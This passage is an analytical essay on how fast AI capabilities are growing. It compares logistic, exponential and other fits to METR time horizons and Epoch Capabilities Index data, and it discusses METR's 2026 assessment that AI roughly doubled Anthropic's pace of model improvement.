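Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, and its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They concluded that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods.

The two error figures are not a fair test of the curves. Both curves were judged on the same points used to fit them, and the logistic curve has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. METR's line also minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally at two seconds and at two hours. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in minutes, then compared the curves by the same measure.

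The newest models almost entirely determine which curve has the lowest squared error. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the squared error, while giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of METR's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. Refitting the logistic curve to METR's published horizons, with the inflection held at 6 June 2025, gives an early doubling time of about twelve weeks. Extended back to 2019, that curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. The measured value was two seconds, but the difference adds almost nothing to the squared error.

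A curve's error depends heavily on what it was fitted to. The Wharton team also built models in which an AI system's basic abilities and its reasoning grow separately and multiply each other. When both grow exponentially, the squared error is 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simpler exponential. The more flexible model did worse because the team had fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks, not to the horizons in minutes.

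Fitting two S-curves instead gives an error of 204. In this fit, basic abilities reach their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the date from the single sigmoid. Both analyses use the same measurements, so the gap suggests that the data only loosely determine the date.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They are right that the forecasts are fragile. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so METR's excellent fit could not rule out a plateau. In their paper's original title, they asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially. In the title of *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, they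 deny it, which is a stronger claim than the fit can support. They keep the modest aim, however, and also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

METR replies that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that when only the left side of the curve can be fitted, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The second reason is sound, but the first is mistaken because a logistic curve can fit growth that hasn't slowed, even though the data don't determine its ceiling.

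Later models provided a better test than either side's fit. METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the models on either side of June 2025. The Wharton curve has its inflection at half its ceiling, so it levels off at about three and a half hours. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, but the 15 models do not include it. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so that result alone could not have refuted the curve. A chart in Astral Codex Ten shows that the next model released after the analysis departed from the curve.

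The change of tasks does not fully explain the miss. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the Wharton curve's ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about five and a half hours. Barry's harshest combination of adjustments puts Opus 4.6 at a little over five hours, just under that ceiling, but the same proportional cut would leave Mythos Preview at nearly seven. Horizons did not plateau at the level of the Wharton curve, though the data do not rule out a higher plateau.

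METR's original exponential was also too low. A trend that doubles every 207 days and reaches one working month in mid-2029 gives about 2.6 hours for early February 2026, less than a quarter of the figure for Opus 4.6. The newer models' results are evidence against an early plateau, but they do not confirm the seven-month doubling. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the pace had changed by then.

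### Four trends that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses the same statistical method to compare four possible trends in AI ability over time. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI system together, as examiners do for questions and students. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's formula does not do explicitly. Because ability here corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic trend means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

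The table gives the mean dates at which each trend reaches 50% horizons of one working month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold is associated with the forecasting group AI Futures and its estimate of when AI could automate coding.

| Trend in ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
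| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | none | almost never |

All four trends predict held-out results about equally well. The linear and quadratic trends give dates ten months apart for one-month tasks, with overlapping intervals, but two and a half years apart at the higher threshold. Moss notes that the intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

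The saturating trend raises a harder problem because, unlike the others, it may never reach the threshold. The power law allowed for growth slower or faster than exponential, and the estimate was slightly faster, with no support for slower growth. But the saturating curve fits as well as the rest, so every measurement so far is consistent with both continued growth without slowing and a plateau soon.

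Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of dates that the analyst considers plausible and uses the data to narrow it. In this case the data hardly changed the range, so any singularity date the model produced came from the analyst's initial assumptions.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, answered that the measurements go back to 2019 and that most of the curves would fit the early models badly. Kwa guessed that a linear trend, or a power law slightly faster than linear, would fit the whole period best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data and found the four trends about as hard to tell apart as before, although no single smooth curve fit a visible kink in 2024 well.

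In the same post, Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which systems succeed four times out of five, are about ten times too long for a task picked at random, because unusually hard tasks pull the success rate down. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so METR's estimates already account for much of this effect. Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss withdrew the description of what METR computes but kept the lower estimates. The dispute affects the level of the curve far more than its shape. On the linear trend, the stricter definition moves the date when systems reach 80% success on one-month tasks from February 2029 to October 2030.

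### Equal factors and equal gains

All these fits assume that the vertical axis is meaningful. On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because each is a tenfold increase. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, but replaced the straight line with a curve that can bend.

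The curve is nearly straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is barely harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one, so the first tenfold step is much easier than the second. The bent curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight one on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation around GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two curves give nearly the same horizons.

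This affects the shape of the trend because leading models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and late 2024. On that stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Even if ability had risen at a steady rate, a correctly calculated horizon would have risen quickly while models crossed the stretch and more slowly afterwards. An analyst could have mistaken this for a burst of progress followed by a plateau.

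METR's published line does not show such a jump, apparently because METR, by assuming a straight line, drew a good chart of ability on its tasks and labelled it with somewhat inaccurate times. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the results almost matched METR's points (R² = 0.996). The researchers do not challenge the exponential growth, but they warn that if METR adds tasks longer than 30 hours, difficulty may rise faster or slower there than it has so far, and the old line could not be used to predict which.

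Even with a corrected conversion, it would still be unclear whether general capability has a natural scale, as temperature and distance do. Test scores can rank people without establishing how far apart their abilities are. Someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test has done better than someone who scores four, but that doesn't make them 50% better at mathematics.

METR's formula illustrates the problem. Suppose the time horizon doubles at a steady pace and β is 1. The table shows the same progress on three scales.

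| Doublings so far | Time horizon (hours) | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 67% |
| 5 | 32 | 80% |
| 6 | 64 | 89% |

The first column rises in a straight line, the second is exponential, and the third is exactly a logistic curve, with its inflection point when the horizon reaches eight hours. Each column can be calculated from either of the others, so the results do not favour one shape over another.

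The size of a particular advance also depends on whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more minutes to the time horizon than all the progress from the beginning of the series to Opus 4.5, but it was about a twelfth of the progress since GPT-2 when measured in doublings. Few people would accept that this one step exceeded all earlier progress, though that follows if capability is proportional to the time horizon.

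Claims about a curve's shape therefore need to name the quantity being measured. "The time horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially" can be tested, as can a forecast that it will level off. "AI capability is growing exponentially" can't be tested until someone defines a unit of capability, and neither can the opposite claim in the Wharton team's later title. A change of scale can create or remove a knee, an inflection point or a breakpoint, but it can't change which of two models is ahead on the tasks or the date when a model first succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks, which is the same in every column.

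Time has an advantage over an abstract score because employers pay for it. But the time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours would therefore take a maintainer roughly half an hour to an hour and a half. This difference would only shift the trend up or down if the ratio were constant, but it would bend the trend if the ratio changed with the length of the task.

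The horizon can become infinite while ability stays finite. If an AI system could complete at least half of all tasks that human experts can do, however long they take, its 50% horizon would be infinite. Kwa and colleagues infer that if anyone builds such a system, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. The formula would then have a finite-time singularity, which would mean only that AI had matched human experts at that level of reliability.

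METR has published many of these caveats itself. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa writes that people overstate the precision of the measurements, and admits to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A longer horizon also doesn't directly mean less human work, because a system that needs help half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. On faster-than-exponential growth, Kwa notes that one poorly known parameter in the AI Futures model, how quickly doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

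Kwa still stands by the long-run slope, a doubling every six or seven months, and by the straight-line extrapolation to one-month tasks around 2030. The slope is the best-supported part of METR's work, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000 and even large errors in timing hardly change it. The extrapolation also depends on the line staying straight, and the models released in the following months were already well above it.

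## Whether AI progress has changed pace

The models of early 2026 did much better than METR's seven-month doubling time predicted. Either progress had sped up, or METR's first estimate of the growth rate was too low. A change in the growth rate is the only kind of knee that an analyst can test for without relying on a chart's scale or an externally chosen threshold. The test requires a measure that covers several generations of models and a way to distinguish a real change in the rate from noise.

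### Finding a breakpoint

A single benchmark is a poor measure of pace because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weak models, hard ones distinguish between strong models, and results from models tested on both make it possible to place all the models on the same scale. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The ratio between two slopes of ECI score over time doesn't depend on these arbitrary numbers, but using it to compare pace requires assuming that every point is an equal gain.

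Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It took the 17 scores that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that met at the breakpoint. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest total squared error. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

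Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have two more adjustable constants. Epoch AI compared the two fits with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra constants, and the result favoured two lines by 13.5 to 1. With only 17 points, a standard correction for small samples reduces this to about 4 to 1 or less. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1, so some acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain.

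The date is also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, just after that interval ends. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. If these models caused a sudden jump in scores, a fit made of two connected lines could approximate the jump only by changing slope before it happened.

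### Eight curves and unseen data

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up gradually, which its first analysis had not done. This later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, compares eight curves.

| Curve | Score at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump and change slope once |
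| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined lines if the data justify a break | Can change slope once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

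Epoch AI applied the curves to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. Because the second metric is a logarithm, an exponential curve there means that the horizon itself grows double exponentially.

The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. They ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. This is a much fairer test than the Wharton team's, because an extra constant that only captures noise makes predictions worse. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

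On three of the metrics, progress had accelerated compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Splitting the data into reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best description across these three, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fit individual metrics nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have drawn the second line before the first few reasoning models existed, and it does not help predict the next break.

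The WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It adds that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

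The exception matters because the other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. An acceleration there may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models begins in September 2024, 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The division between the two groups is somewhat rough, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

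The reasoning line stayed nearly straight for 21 months, which is some evidence that the pace did not keep rising during that time. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the data, 162.5 points, in June 2026. By 1 September no model had beaten it, although the trend had reached about 165. This is little evidence of a plateau, since a similar gap between records, three and a half months, followed o1 in December 2024.

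### A temporary gain from a new method

Reinforcement learning could have sped up AI progress only while developers were rapidly increasing their spending on it. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's enlarged task suite, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

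Suppose that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share reaches 11% after two years and 37% after three. At that rate it would pass 100% during the fourth year, so by then its growth must slow to that of the total. Progress that depended on the faster growth would slow too, even if the method worked as well as before. This resembles the S-curve of a single paradigm, except that the budget sets the limit. The ECI trend was still a straight line in June 2026, which shows that the slowdown had not come by then, but the forecast allows for it to come as late as 2027.

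Revenue provides a check that doesn't involve benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could come from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's did. But at those rates, the total grows eightfold only if Anthropic starts the year with about 70% of the revenue. If its share was smaller, at least one of the companies was growing faster than before.

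### When faster research keeps getting faster

Progress could keep accelerating without any new method if better AI sped up AI research. Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a condition for acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the cumulative research effort on it doubles. Progress accelerates when r is greater than 1, assuming that AI does all the research, the supply of chips is fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software.

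Under these assumptions, the doubling times follow a simple rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts with a doubling that takes twelve months.

| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

With r = 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the last, but AI systems do the research twice as fast, so it takes only 71% as long. All the doublings together would take 41 months, which makes the growth hyperbolic. With r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long, even though AI does all the work.

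Ideas can therefore get harder to find while r stays above 1. In Bloom and colleagues' chip data, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled about four times. If total effort grew at a similar rate, r was about five. That did not set off an explosion, because people did most of the research and their number did not grow in proportion to transistors.

Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. If a hundredfold increase in AI labour makes research only ten times faster because the number of chips for experiments is fixed, r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much labour AI adds and how much faster the extra labour makes research.

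### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

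The published part of the case is mostly about AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR could examine AECI for both public and unreleased models, though it did not test the unreleased ones itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR learned when each unreleased model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones.

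| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these fit the data about equally well. Assumptions that stretch the top of the difficulty scale make recent gains look larger. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the later increase. Not everyone on the team agreed on the overall estimate.

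Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by 20.4 points between February 2024 and September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose by 15.6 points up to the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. But if the second period runs to 1 September, when Anthropic had still not improved on Fable 5, the ratio is only 1.3. Both ratios are within METR's range, and the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the timing of the last big release.

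METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It judged that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

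Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore argue about the AECI slope but have to take much of the case for AI's role on trust. Some facts support that trust. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for its work, although companies give it free access and tokens. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

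The exact figure also mattered for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at about twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In the public version of a report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

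### What sped Anthropic up

Some of the gain may be a single jump, since Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a new class, larger than its Opus models. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored about one point above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, but the unreleased ones are not, because they continue along a steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's chart found both a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards 1.63 times the earlier one, so the growth rate changed even on this reading.

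The steeper slope could still have an ordinary cause. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate then, but its pace about doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024. If the two accelerations had different causes and their effects compounded, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

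This explanation fits the public scores well and doesn't require any feedback from AI. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in scaling up the training rather than in introducing it. METR already gives other factors a large role in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's break occurs. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why the faster pace lasted until October 2026, and Anthropic's redactions matter most for that question.

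Computing power is another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because experiments use compute too. However, Anthropic bought the extra chips because of AI, so AI is indirectly responsible for part of their effect. The distinction between labour and compute matters for forecasts because a company can copy AI workers more easily than it can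 obtain chips.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much labour AI must be adding if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so their growth rates add. If software normally supplies a share s of the growth and the growth of compute stays the same, doubling the overall pace requires

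software speed-up = 1 + 1/s

This gives a factor of 3 if s is one-half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold. This is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because people are poor judges of their own speed and Tadepalli's extra compute would lower the labour needed.

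Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. This is because the feedback loop has three links: better AI has to add research labour, the labour has to add to total research effort, and the effort has to produce better AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first link. A twofold speed-up also rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power holds research back, but the shortage could become severe later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

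It will take time to see whether the pace keeps rising. The current pace on METR's chart is about 29 AECI points a year. If it holds, the score rises by 14.5 points in six months and 29 in a year. If it doubles every year, the score rises by about 17 points in six months and 42 in a year. The two projections differ by only three points after six months, about the size of the error in a single recent model's ECI score, but by 13 after a year.

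### From faster research to finished work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. In December 2025 the group revised its model and predicted that coding would be fully automated about three years later than its earlier model had, mostly because it expected AI to speed up research less before then. METR's estimate weakens this reason for the later date. Mowshowitz thinks a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of even *AI 2027*. But the estimate concerns only one input to the forecast, which also depends heavily on how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier.

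Anthropic's figures can also be used to test Narayanan's argument that automating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He adds that others at METR disagree. METR estimates that the resulting AI models then improved about twice as fast.

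The gain in code therefore led to a much smaller gain in model progress, as Narayanan would expect. But Cotra's calculation shows that a large gain in labour is compatible with a twofold gain in progress, so the difference is not evidence that progress failed to accelerate. Narayanan's argument is stronger against forecasts that infer the rate of progress directly from the amount of code, or faster economic growth directly from better models. METR calls the link between well-specified tasks and broader work uncertain.

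Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their AI systems can complete in real research work. METR has stopped extending its time-horizon series, so some forecasters infer the horizons of new models from their ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, these inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

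These ratios are a serious objection to reading an inferred horizon as the length of job an AI system can do in a company. Part of the difference may come from whose working time is measured, since METR's outside contractors were much slower than the staff who maintained the same software. The inferred horizons also extend beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

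A constant ratio would not affect the pace of progress, however. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, real research work would follow the inferred curve about 22 months later and rise just as steeply. Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap widened. If that continues, benchmarks will have overstated the acceleration in real work. So far the comparison covers about four months, in which METR's trend would produce only one doubling.
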